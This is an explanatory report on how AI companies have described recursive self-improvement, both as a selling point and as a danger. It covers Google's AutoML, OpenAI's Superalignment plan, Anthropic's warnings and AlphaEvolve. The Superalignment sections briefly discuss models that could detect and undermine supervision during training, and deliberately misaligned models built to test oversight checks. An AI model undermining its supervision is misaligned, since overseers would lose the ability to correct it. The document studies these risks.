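# How AI companies have described self-improving AI, as a selling point and as a danger

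## What self-improving AI means, and how to read a company's words about it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. In "full" RSI, the process runs without meaningful human involvement. No company has yet shown a system that does this. But companies have been describing software that helps to build AI since at least 2017, when Google began promoting a program that designs neural networks, the webs of adjustable numbers inside most modern AI. In advertisements, research plans, investor documents, testimony, safety policies and public appeals, companies have presented self-improvement sometimes as a convenience or a competitive edge, and sometimes as a way for people to lose control of the technology. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each presented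 it both ways.

The obvious account, which may be true, is that companies first promoted self-improving AI and later warned about it. Testing that account takes some preparation, because the terms cover several different things and because a company faces very different consequences for a mistake in an advertisement than for one in a filing to a securities regulator.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked on German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. The paper grew out of talks he had given from 1962 on, and most discussions of self-improving AI still start from it.

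Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Since people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it could build one better than itself. Good left that step implicit, but the philosopher David Chalmers spells it out in *The Singularity* (2010). The new machine would be a better designer still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

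Chalmers also says the argument works only if intelligence can be compared between systems and each machine actually uses its capacity to build the next. He calls anything that stops this from happening a "defeater", such as a disaster, a lack of inclination, or active prevention by people. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without permanently stopping it, is similar to active prevention but milder.

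The size of each step also matters. Chalmers gives an extreme case in which a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes half a year. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Physics forbids this, as he says, but the physical limits may be very far above us. If the gain in intelligence instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become even 22% more intelligent than the first. Both cases are recursive, but only the first is an explosion, and we can't tell from Good's reasoning alone which one we would get. That is partly why companies now try to measure an acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than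 it would without.

Good saw both the promise and the danger in his first paper, which opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He called this machine the last invention people would need to make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage almost always drop the condition. Chalmers's quotation, for example, stops just before it. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Good's emphasis had moved from hope to dread over three decades.

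### Four meanings of self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Its use has since broadened. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found researchers using "self-improvement" for chatbots that revise their own answers, models that train on text they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that run whole research projects. Companies also define it differently. Some count any way that AI feeds back into building models, while others count only the fully autonomous kind, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Four meanings are useful for sorting companies' claims.

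**A program searches for good designs within limits set by people.** Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that automates steps in building a machine-learning model, such as choosing its structure or settings. Neural architecture search is an AutoML method in which a program proposes, trains and scores many network designs. Suppose an engineer wants a network that recognises photographs and allows up to twenty layers, each of one of five types. The program trains a design, scores it on photographs it hasn't seen, uses the score to decide what to try next, and repeats this thousands of times. The best design may well beat anything the engineer would have come up with, but the program can't invent a sixth type of layer, and the resulting network recognises photographs rather than designing other networks. Google's AutoML marketing falls into this category. *Self-Reference in Large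 Language Models* (2026) cites a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that counts architecture search as "weak" recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which returns diminish because the framework doesn't change. "Strong" RSI requires the ability to improve to get better too, and the paper found no deployed system that had convincingly reached it.

**AI assists human researchers.** An engineer decides what to build, Claude writes the code, and the engineer reviews it. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that by May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging. Even at that percentage, this is a claim about assistance. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that in this sense a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since people already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

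**AI completes research tasks under direction.** Here the system takes on a whole task and returns a result. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, teams of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

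OpenAI's "research intern", its goal for September 2026, belongs in this group because the company defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. So does Anthropic's statement, also from September, that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" is a strong word for what the company described to ABC News, which is that Claude can do most of such a task from a high-level prompt, under supervision. OpenAI's goal for March 2028, an "automated AI researcher" that carries out AI research projects, could belong in this group or the next, depending on how much direction people still give it.

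**AI builds its successor unaided.** This is full recursive self-improvement (RSI), and the only available example is imagined. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic describing a near future in which each version of Claude builds the next without people. Company claims of this kind are forecasts and warnings. Elon Musk made a weaker claim in March, that his company xAI is moving in this direction, with humans "gradually getting less and less in the loop."

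"AI R&D automation" means using AI systems to do some or all of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. The phrase covers everything from AI that assists human researchers to AI that builds its successor without human help. That breadth makes it convenient, but it also makes it unclear how much automation a company means.

Directed research differs from building a successor unaided more in who picks the problem and who notices that an approach has failed than in how hard the tasks are. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had human researchers grade the attempts. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at taking feedback and abandoning ideas that had plainly stopped working. Models change quickly, so the experiment illustrates this difference better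 than it shows how close current models are to working unaided. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that the gains from one cycle have to raise the capacity for the next. A rising share of AI-written code doesn't by itself show that this is happening.

Distinguishing these meanings resolves some apparent contradictions. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that after Anthropic's June essay, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. Anthropic had just written, "We are not there yet." Both can be right if OpenAI meant AI speeding up AI research and Anthropic meant an AI designing its own successor. Journalists also switch between the two meanings. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines RSI as improvement without human guidance, but to show how close it is, cites an OpenAI employee's account of AI systems running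 experiments "as directed by humans".

### What a mistake costs, by type of document

The same sentence about self-improving AI can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what happens to the company if the claim turns out to be false. The penalties below are a rough outline of those under US law.

| Document | Main readers | What the company wants | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
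| Advertisement | Customers | Sales | Regulators and rivals can act on false factual claims; vague boasts are mostly safe |
| Research plan | Researchers, recruits, the press | Talent, prestige | Embarrassment when a dated goal slips |
| Pitch deck (slides for private investors) | Funds and wealthy individuals | Money at a high valuation | Fraud law applies, but investors generally have to show intent or recklessness, and few outsiders see the slides |
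| Prospectus | Public investors, the securities regulator | To sell shares and avoid lawsuits later | Buyers can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission without proving intent |
| Testimony | Legislators | Trust, and laws it can live with | A knowing lie can be a crime; a bad forecast is not |
| Voluntary safety policy | Regulators, staff, critics | Trust, and room to set its own rules | Mostly criticism, though California can now fine the largest developers for breaking their published policies |
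| Open letter | The public, governments, rivals | Action by others, reputation | Very little, unless it contains a promise that outsiders can check |

The prospectus (Form S-1, or S-1/A once amended) is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It includes risk factors, which are passages that warn investors what could harm the company. Lawyers like to include every plausible risk, because shareholders have a hard time suing over a danger the company disclosed. So a risk factor about self-improving AI is weak evidence that the executives are worried. A factual boast in the same filing deserves more weight than it would on a product page, because the company can be held liable if the claim is false.

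Safety policies have a different weakness. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. It sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability that call for new safeguards, reports or a halt. The company usually writes these thresholds and also judges whether a model has crossed them. Outsiders sometimes check the reasoning, and their criticism can embarrass the company, but it is not legal action. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research and development, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

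It helps to check a company's public appeals for conditions. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. But Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow or pause, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise doesn't require the company to do anything until its rivals act.

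### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that companies first presented self-improvement as a benefit and later presented it as a risk instead. The other is that they do both at the same time, telling investors about the benefits and lawmakers about the risks.

A reader can test for a shift over time by comparing the same type of document from the same company across years. If the company's product pages and investor decks from 2026 warn about self-improving AI where earlier ones promoted it, the shift is real. Testing for a split between audiences means comparing what the company told each of them in the same few months. A split would show up if the company described self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and to legislators as a hazard during that period.

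Comparing everything companies said in 2017 with everything they said in 2026 would be misleading. Neither Anthropic nor safety frameworks for frontier AI existed in 2017, so the later statements would sound more worried even if nobody had changed their mind. The statements are also about different kinds of AI. Google was selling a search through a set of designs that people had defined, whereas Anthropic's gravest warnings are about AI building its successor without human help, so a company can sell the first and fear the second without contradicting itself.

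Some of the evidence doesn't fit either hypothesis well. Over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of AI speeding up the company's own research, and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the growing dangers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Both were public blog posts, so neither the date nor the audience explains the difference between them. In November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage in which Anthropic expected Claude to discover compute multipliers "entirely by itself". A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that produces the same model with less computing power, and the passage presents this simply as an advantage. It appeared five months after the June warning, which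 weakens the idea that the warning replaced the pitch.

A warning can also work as marketing, because a company that says its product may soon build its own successor is also making a claim about how good the product is. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in Anthropic's June essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Readers can't tell the two apart by tone alone. They can learn more from whether a company that changed its language also accepted constraints, such as a delayed model, a threshold that really halts work, or a rule that somebody else can enforce.

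## Product marketing: automated machine learning as a convenience

The best-known sales pitch for software that builds AI came on 17 May 2017, when Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the company's annual developer conference that neural networks could now design other neural networks. He called the approach AutoML. Analytics India Magazine (2017) reported that he asked the audience to think of the candidate designs as "baby neural nets", which another network searches through to find the best one. According to Futurism (2017), he also recalled his team joking that they had achieved "AI inception", after the Christopher Nolan film about dreams within dreams.

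Google gave AutoML little time in its I/O 2017 keynote, which ran for about two hours. Smith (2017), in *The Google I/O 2017 Keynote Live Blog*, logged AutoML at 1:19 p.m. and a different subject at 1:20, whereas printed photo albums got roughly four minutes.

In *Making AI work for everyone*, a post Google published alongside the speech, Pichai wrote that designing neural networks took so much time and expertise that only a small community could do it. He hoped that within three to five years AutoML would take "an ability that a few PhDs have today" and give it to hundreds of thousands of developers, who would design networks for their own needs. He went further in an e-mail quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, writing that AutoML "could accelerate the whole field". Pichai presented faster AI research only as a benefit,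 though companies now discuss it as a possible danger.

### How the search worked

The research behind the announcement came from Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that engineers can write down a network's structure as a string of choices. A program that writes strings can therefore write networks. For their main test they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and repeated four steps:

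1. A small network, the controller, writes out a design one choice at a time. In the basic version it picks, for each layer, the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7) and how many there are (24, 36, 48 or 64). A filter is a little grid of numbers that the network slides across the image to detect a pattern. The controller also picks which earlier layers feed into the new one.
2. The program builds the network and trains it on 45,000 photographs, going through them 50 times.
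3. It scores the network on 5,000 photographs held back from training. The reward is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed. Cubing stretches the gaps between good designs, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.
4. It adjusts the controller so that the choices behind a better-than-usual design become more likely.

The fourth step is where the learning happens. For a batch of m designs, the program moves the controller's parameters θ in the direction

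(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the t-th choice in a design, Rₖ is the reward for design k, and b is a running average of earlier accuracies. The gradient term, ∇ log P, is the direction that makes a choice more likely, and Rₖ − b determines the size of the step and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. If b is 0.75 and a design earns 0.80, every choice in that design becomes slightly more likely, including the bad ones. It takes thousands of designs for good choices to gain more than bad ones, which is why the method needed so much computing.

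Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight designs at a time, so 800 graphics processors were busy at once. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that the run took two weeks. That comes to 11,200 processor-days, or about 31 years on a single chip. In that time the program tried 12,800 designs. With 64 combinations of filter settings per layer, there are about 10²⁷ possible fifteen-layer networks, not counting the different ways to connect the layers. In a separate language experiment, the controller, guided by the scores, found clearly better designs than a random search did.

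The photograph results also depended on people. Zoph and Le ran another small search to tune the winning design's training settings, decided where certain layers could go, and widened the best network by hand.

| Design | What people contributed | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Search, basic version | The menu of choices | 5.50% |
| Search, controller also picks the filters' step size | A larger menu | 6.01% |
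| Search with two pooling layers, which shrink the image | A revised menu and the position of those layers | 4.47% |
| The same network, widened | 40 extra filters in every layer | 3.65% |
| DenseNet | The whole design | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, a later variant | The whole design | 3.46% |

The headline figure of 3.65% is better than the result for one human design but worse than that for another, DenseNet-BC. Zoph and Le listed both, but argued that DenseNet-BC was not an exact comparison because it used a parameter-saving trick that they had not. The search did better on the language benchmark, where it produced a component for predicting the next word that reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. A perplexity of 62 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely words. *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network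 Architecture* (Le and Zoph, 2017), which described the work to the public on the day of Pichai's speech, called the accuracies "on par" with those of expert designs, a fair and, if anything, modest description.

### Why the loop did not improve its own designer

Pichai's phrase about neural nets designing neural nets sounds like Good's argument, but the winning network could only classify photographs, so it could not design another network.

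The controller improved during the run, but only in a limited sense. Zoph and Le had built it with two layers of 35 units each, and the search changed the numbers inside those units. It did not change the number of layers, the menu of choices, the scoring rule or the method of learning from scores. People changed those later. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Le and two colleagues gave the controller one layer of 100 units and replaced its learning rule with one that they found faster and more stable.

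The researchers could in principle have used the search to design the controller itself. But scoring a single candidate controller would have required running a whole search with it, which means training 12,800 networks. Trying 12,800 controllers would have taken about 164 million training runs, and people would still have defined the set of possible controllers.

### From the stage to a product

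Eight months later, on 17 January 2018, Google launched a product called Cloud AutoML. Li, in *Google's Cloud AutoML service handles all the heavy work*, presented it as the finished form of what Pichai had described on stage. Customers uploaded photographs through a drag-and-drop page and got back a model that recognised their contents. Google's *Cloud AutoML* promised a simple trial model in minutes and a full one in as little as a day. Urban Outfitters was evaluating the service as a way to tag clothes by pattern and neckline. Disney was using it to label merchandise by character, and the Zoological Society of London hoped it would sort millions of wildlife photographs by species. Vanian (2018) described the service as part of Google's effort to win cloud-computing customers against strong competition from Amazon and Microsoft.

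In May 2017 Google promised that developers would design new networks. By January 2018 the promise had changed slightly, and customers could supply pictures without having to think about a network at all.

The launch post credited two techniques, neural architecture search and transfer learning, but didn't indicate how much each contributed. In transfer learning, engineers take a network already trained on a large collection of images and adjust it to a smaller, more specific collection. The post's only accuracy comparison, given without figures, was that the service made fewer mistakes on public collections such as CIFAR than "generic ML APIs", meaning ready-made recognition services. A model trained on the customer's own categories should beat a general-purpose one whether or not a program designed its layers, so the comparison can't show that the search helped.

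### The other sellers

Google had entered an existing market, as software that chose models and settings automatically had been around since at least 2013. Fast Forward Labs (2018), a machine-learning research firm, observed that after Google's announcement people strongly associated automated machine learning with neural nets designing neural nets. Other vendors used the term for something more modest, which they sold mainly as a remedy for a labour shortage. SiliconANGLE's *H2O.ai launches a new tool to automate AI development* (2017) called the lack of AI experts an open secret and described several software makers rushing to fill the gap.

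H2O.ai's Driverless AI worked on tables of business data. It automated feature engineering, which means computing new columns from existing ones to make predictions more accurate, then tried out algorithms and settings and combined the best. In its *Driverless AI Blog* (2017), H2O.ai estimated that feature engineering took about 80% of a data scientist's time. The company compared the product to "a Kaggle Grandmaster in a box", after the top rank on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and reported that it had done nearly as well as the best grandmasters in several contests.

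DataRobot aimed at much the same buyers. In a July 2017 release for the insurance industry, DataRobot (2017) offered to enable analysts "of all skill levels to perform as data scientists", and by December it was offering machine learning to "any business user". Both companies cited the consultancy McKinsey's projection that the United States would soon be short of 1.5 million managers and analysts who could work with data. DataRobot used the projection to advertise a seminar for executives.

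H2O.ai promoted its software with slogans that, out of context, could describe recursive self-improvement. *H2O.ai Raises $40 Million to Democratize Artificial Intelligence for the Enterprise*, a funding announcement carried by AECCafe, described Driverless AI as using "AI to do AI". An early 2018 release, *H2O.ai announces new innovations of the award-winning product that uses AI*, said the purpose was "to advance AI in the enterprise". The software itself did something more limited, for example working out which columns in an insurer's spreadsheet predict a claim.

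Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, made the most sweeping pitch at a Google developer event in March 2018. He suggested that a hundred times as much computing might one day replace machine-learning expertise, and his one example was neural architecture search.

### The case that Google overstated it

Rachel Thomas, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning to people without a research background, criticized these claims in July 2018. She argued mainly that Google had automated the wrong step. She had counted more than thirty tasks in a machine-learning project, and choosing an architecture was rarely the hardest or the slowest. Cleaning the data usually took far longer. She also had seen no evidence that every new problem needs its own network, as Pichai's vision of hundreds of thousands of developers designing networks seemed to assume.

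Thomas also thought that Google was combining two opposed ideas. Transfer learning works because a network trained on one set of pictures learns features, such as edges and corners, that turn up in other pictures too. Designing a new architecture for each problem assumes the opposite, that problems differ enough to need different structures. A new architecture also starts with no trained weights, so it has nothing to transfer. She did think it would be sensible for a few researchers to run the expensive search once and publish the trained network for everyone else to adapt.

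Then there was the price. One Google search had used 450 processors for a week, or 3,150 processor-days. A newer method from Carnegie Mellon University and DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, matched its accuracy on CIFAR-10 in four. Dean himself had co-written a paper on a search about 1,000 times cheaper than the standard kind, only a month before he talked about using 100 times more computing. Thomas pointed out that Google sells computing and has more of it than almost anyone, so it benefits if customers believe that computing is what they lack. She was careful to add that this didn't make the claims false. (Her own organisation had a stake too, since it taught the transfer-learning approach that she was recommending.)

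Google had evidence against part of this criticism. The search found designs that matched or beat those of experts on standard tests. Thomas acknowledged that AmoebaNet, which came out of that 3,150-day search, had become the cheapest network to train on a large image benchmark using a single machine, once people added some of fast.ai's training methods. Google's researchers had also reused designs as she recommended, finding a building block on small images and assembling it into a network for large ones. The search was therefore worth doing, at least for a few laboratories.

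The evidence doesn't support the idea that computing could replace expertise. In the same month as Dean's talk, Google's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) credited its best results to "modern hardware, expert knowledge, and evolution", with researchers supplying sophisticated building blocks and a good starting point. A later Google post, *Introducing Model Search*, acknowledged that such searches often need thousands of trained models and rely on human knowledge that transfers poorly from one field to another. There were also other ways to help non-experts. Thomas (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML*, told an AutoML workshop that fast.ai had helped that many people without using any methods from the AutoML literature. Her figure doesn't measure how well those people did, but it weakens the suggestion that ordinary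 developers needed a machine to design their networks.

### Why there were almost no warnings

Nine company documents from November 2016 to early 2018 are a fair sample of how companies presented these products to the public. Five are from Google: the original paper, Le and Zoph's post, Pichai's post, the Cloud AutoML launch and Google Brain's review of its work in 2017. Three are from H2O.ai and one is from DataRobot. None of them warns that software that builds AI could improve beyond human control. The sample leaves out manuals, contracts, sales calls and the full text of Pichai's speech, so someone may have raised this risk elsewhere.

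The documents do contain cautious words, but about other things. Le and Zoph promised "careful analysis and testing" of the machine-made designs to understand them better. When H2O.ai wrote that customers could deploy models "safely", it meant that the software guards against over-fitting, in which a model memorises the quirks of its training data and then fails on new cases. To build trust, the company offered plain-English explanations and, in *H2Oai NVIDIA Bring Fast Accurate Interpretable Driverless AI* (2017), automatic reports for regulators. In its own demonstration, Driverless AI built a new column from each customer's sex and education to predict who would default on a credit card. The company presented this as time saved and missed a more ordinary hazard, which is that US law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex.

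Google's product pages for Cloud AutoML may have carried no warning because there was nothing to warn about. The software could not change the set of options it searched, so it was not going to get out of control. But Google also made broader claims for the technology, and it attached no caution to those either. In its review of 2017, Google called automated machine learning "a fundamental capability" that truly intelligent systems would need, and *An Overview of Google's Work on AutoML and Future Directions* (Dean, 2019) outlined future systems that would solve new problems automatically.

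Buyers' concerns explain much about which risks H2O.ai and DataRobot addressed. An insurer that can't hire data scientists wants to know whether the model is accurate and whether the regulator will accept it, and the vendors addressed both concerns. This explanation doesn't apply to Zoph and Le's paper, because they wrote it for other researchers.

It's also possible that the people building AutoML and the people worrying about self-improving AI weren't reading each other's work. Zoph and Le cited earlier work on program synthesis, evolutionary methods and "learning to learn", but not Good or anyone who developed his argument. Gunnar_Zarncke (2017) posted a link to Google's announcement on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses the dangers of advanced AI, under the title *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture (Google Research Blog)*, and nobody commented. One link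 and one reference list are thin evidence. Google Brain did consider some hazards that year, since its review covers privacy and doctored images that fool classifiers, but it didn't treat AutoML as a hazard.

The vendors' marketing has since changed to emphasize control. In July 2026 DataRobot announced that it was giving businesses "Full Control Over Where and How Their AI Runs", and H2O.ai's current description of itself stresses governance and customers owning their AI. In this small sample of headlines and company boilerplate, the vendors present control as another product feature and do not warn about AI.

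### What the press added

Reporters described an open-ended loop of self-improvement that Google had not, mostly with enthusiasm. Futurism started from Pichai's "inception" joke and reasoned that if AI can improve AI, each human advance leads to a machine-made one, which gives people better tools, "and so on". The article ended with the word "limitless". As the story spread online, some people described software that could copy and improve itself with hardly anyone involved, and wondered why Google seemed so pleased. Nothing in Zoph and Le's paper supports that reading, although Pichai had invited it with his joke.

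MIT Technology Review came closest to raising a concern when its reporter asked Le and Zoph whether they were on track to put themselves out of work. They laughed, and the article then explained that the technique was still too expensive for most companies.

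## Research plans: from a caution to a dated goal

Six years after Le and Zoph laughed at the idea of putting themselves out of work, OpenAI was hiring people to build a machine that could do research. In October 2025, it announced the month by which it hoped to have one. Missing such a date does a company little harm, but laboratories also use research plans to attract recruits, so they usually explain the reasons for their goals.

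### The cautions of 2023

In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI suggested that AI able to speed up science might matter more than everything else. It added that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, "could cause major changes to happen surprisingly quickly" if it could speed up its own progress. OpenAI expected the last stages to go fast even if the change began slowly. It thought a slower "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

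OpenAI didn't specify which junctures were critical or who would call for the slowdown. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil releasing a fine statement on climate change, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is a criticism because the company would keep selling oil in the meantime.

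OpenAI had put the promise of faster science and the danger of a fast takeoff in one paragraph, and others could use it to promote AI or to warn about it. That October, the US Department of Energy (2023) posted slides on AI for science, energy and security that reproduced the passage alongside hopes for faster discovery in chemistry and materials.

Two weeks after OpenAI published its view, Anthropic warned in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that feedback loops from using advanced AI in AI research could make the transition to very capable systems "especially swift". It already saw the beginnings of such a loop. Models that write code were making AI researchers more productive, and Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles, was reducing the need for human feedback. Anthropic added that it might prefer the transition to take centuries,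 but had to prepare for what it expected.

Later in the essay, Constitutional AI reappears as a safety method. Anthropic feared that people would be unable to give advanced systems enough accurate feedback, and concluded that AI would have to partly supervise itself or help people supervise it. The company thus cited one technique both as an early sign of the loop that worried it and as part of the remedy. These positions are compatible, but they mean that even in 2023 Anthropic did not advise keeping AI out of AI research.

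Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research that made models more capable, and that after training the first Claude in spring 2022, it had at first used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It also planned to commit publicly not to build models beyond a certain capability unless it could meet safety standards. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it never discussed incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face pressure to accelerate, and that a company that claims it will resist needs to explain how.

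### An automated alignment researcher

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Developers usually align a chatbot by having people rate its answers, then training the model towards the answers they liked. Leike and Sutskever expected this to fail for systems much smarter than the raters, because the raters could no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

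OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The host of *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, said more bluntly that the team would build a trustworthy researcher and then use it "to solve the rest of the problem". OpenAI proposed three pieces of work to make the first such researcher trustworthy.

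1. Develop a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, by having other AI systems help with the judging. A person may not be able to find the flaw in a very long program, for instance, but can often confirm a flaw that another model points out. The team would also study how a model trained on work that people can check behaves on work that they can't.
2. Validate the result by automatically searching for bad behaviour, and for worrying patterns in the numbers inside the network.
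3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had "secured to date", spread over four years, so the amount it promised would not grow with its supply. If a company has 100 units of computing when it makes such a pledge and 1,000 units four years later, the 20 units it promised are only 2% of its later supply. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left and before the pledge could be tested in full.

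The argument for automating research as a safety measure continued to be made after the team was gone. The argument was that people can check the work of a system about as capable as themselves, but can't reliably check the work of a far more capable one. If somebody is going to build the more capable system anyway, it makes sense to get a human-level system right first and have it work out how to supervise the next. Copies of it could run day and night, giving safety research some chance of keeping up with a field that was itself becoming automated.

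There is now some evidence that the approach can work. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, Claude agents beat two human researchers by a wide margin on one alignment problem. But the problem had a numerical score, which people had designed.

### Why the same researcher could make things worse

An automated researcher reads results, proposes experiments, writes code and runs it. None of these skills is specific to safety, so a system that can do alignment research can probably also do capability research, the work of making models more powerful.

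Suppose that, at today's pace, people need six more years to learn how to control a superintelligence and four more to build one. An automated researcher that triples the speed of both jobs cuts them to two years and sixteen months. The superintelligence still arrives before people can control it, and governments have sixteen months to prepare instead of four years. For the safety work to finish first, automation would have to speed it up more than one and a half times as much as it speeds up the capability work. OpenAI had recognised the general point in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, but also said it was important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise.

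There is reason to expect the ratio to fall if nobody intervenes. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, observed in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. It is comparatively easy to measure whether a new method trains a better model, but much harder to tell whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tried, so an automated researcher will probably get good at capability work first.

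Somebody also has to check the safety research. Anthropic had explained the difficulty in 2023 by noting that a novice chess player can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. If people check every result, the research can go no faster than they can read and understand it, which loses much of the benefit of automating it. If other AI systems do the checking, people have to trust those systems, and models with similar training may well miss the same errors. OpenAI's plan to train misaligned models on purpose would help, but it tests the checks only against faults that researchers thought to plant. In a footnote to the Superalignment post, OpenAI acknowledged that another of its assumptions might fail, namely that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training.

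The plan can still work despite these objections, but only if the automated researcher is good enough to be useful, weak enough for people to check, and stays in that range long enough to produce real results. OpenAI's "roughly human-level" target is meant to fall in this range. Nobody knows how long a laboratory could stay there, particularly if the same system is helping it build more capable ones.

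OpenAI restated the argument on 6 September 2026, in its account of how AI was accelerating its research. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," OpenAI wrote, and more capable systems could help to secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. In 2023 the company had proposed to build an alignment researcher, but by 2026 it was building a general AI researcher that could also work on alignment. This makes the objection about capability work harder to answer, because speeding up that work is now part of the stated purpose.

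The company was also more open about what it didn't know. It wrote that it did not yet know how to get "all the way to aligned, full RSI" safely, that it couldn't assume alignment would keep pace with capabilities, and that the benefits of automated research didn't mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Yet it ended the same post by calling progress toward aligned RSI important for its mission. In *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of its goals, OpenAI is more explicit about depending on AI for alignment research. It believes it will need AI systems working alongside its staff to make enough progress.

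### Good news in 2025

Between the caution of 2023 and the admission of 2026, several companies presented self-improvement as an achievement. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), published on 14 May, announced an agent that searches for better algorithms. Two of the company's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests run and score each version, and a database keeps the promising ones as starting points for the next round.

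The procedure resembles Zoph and Le's search of 2016, in that software proposes designs and learns from their scores. But AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole programs, where the older controller picked from a menu of filter sizes. Its results also fed back into its own machinery, which the older search never managed. Google DeepMind reported these savings:

| Where Google used AlphaEvolve's work | Stated gain |
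|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing recovered, on average |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster |
| Gemini's training as a whole | 1% less time |
| Engineers' work on such routines | Days of automated experiments in place of weeks of expert effort |

The 23% speedup of the routine and the 1% cut in Gemini's training time are the same improvement, which implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Because Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, this is a real but weak feedback loop. If each new Gemini allowed AlphaEvolve to find another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. People also still had to write the tests, which restricts the method to problems where a program can score the answer.

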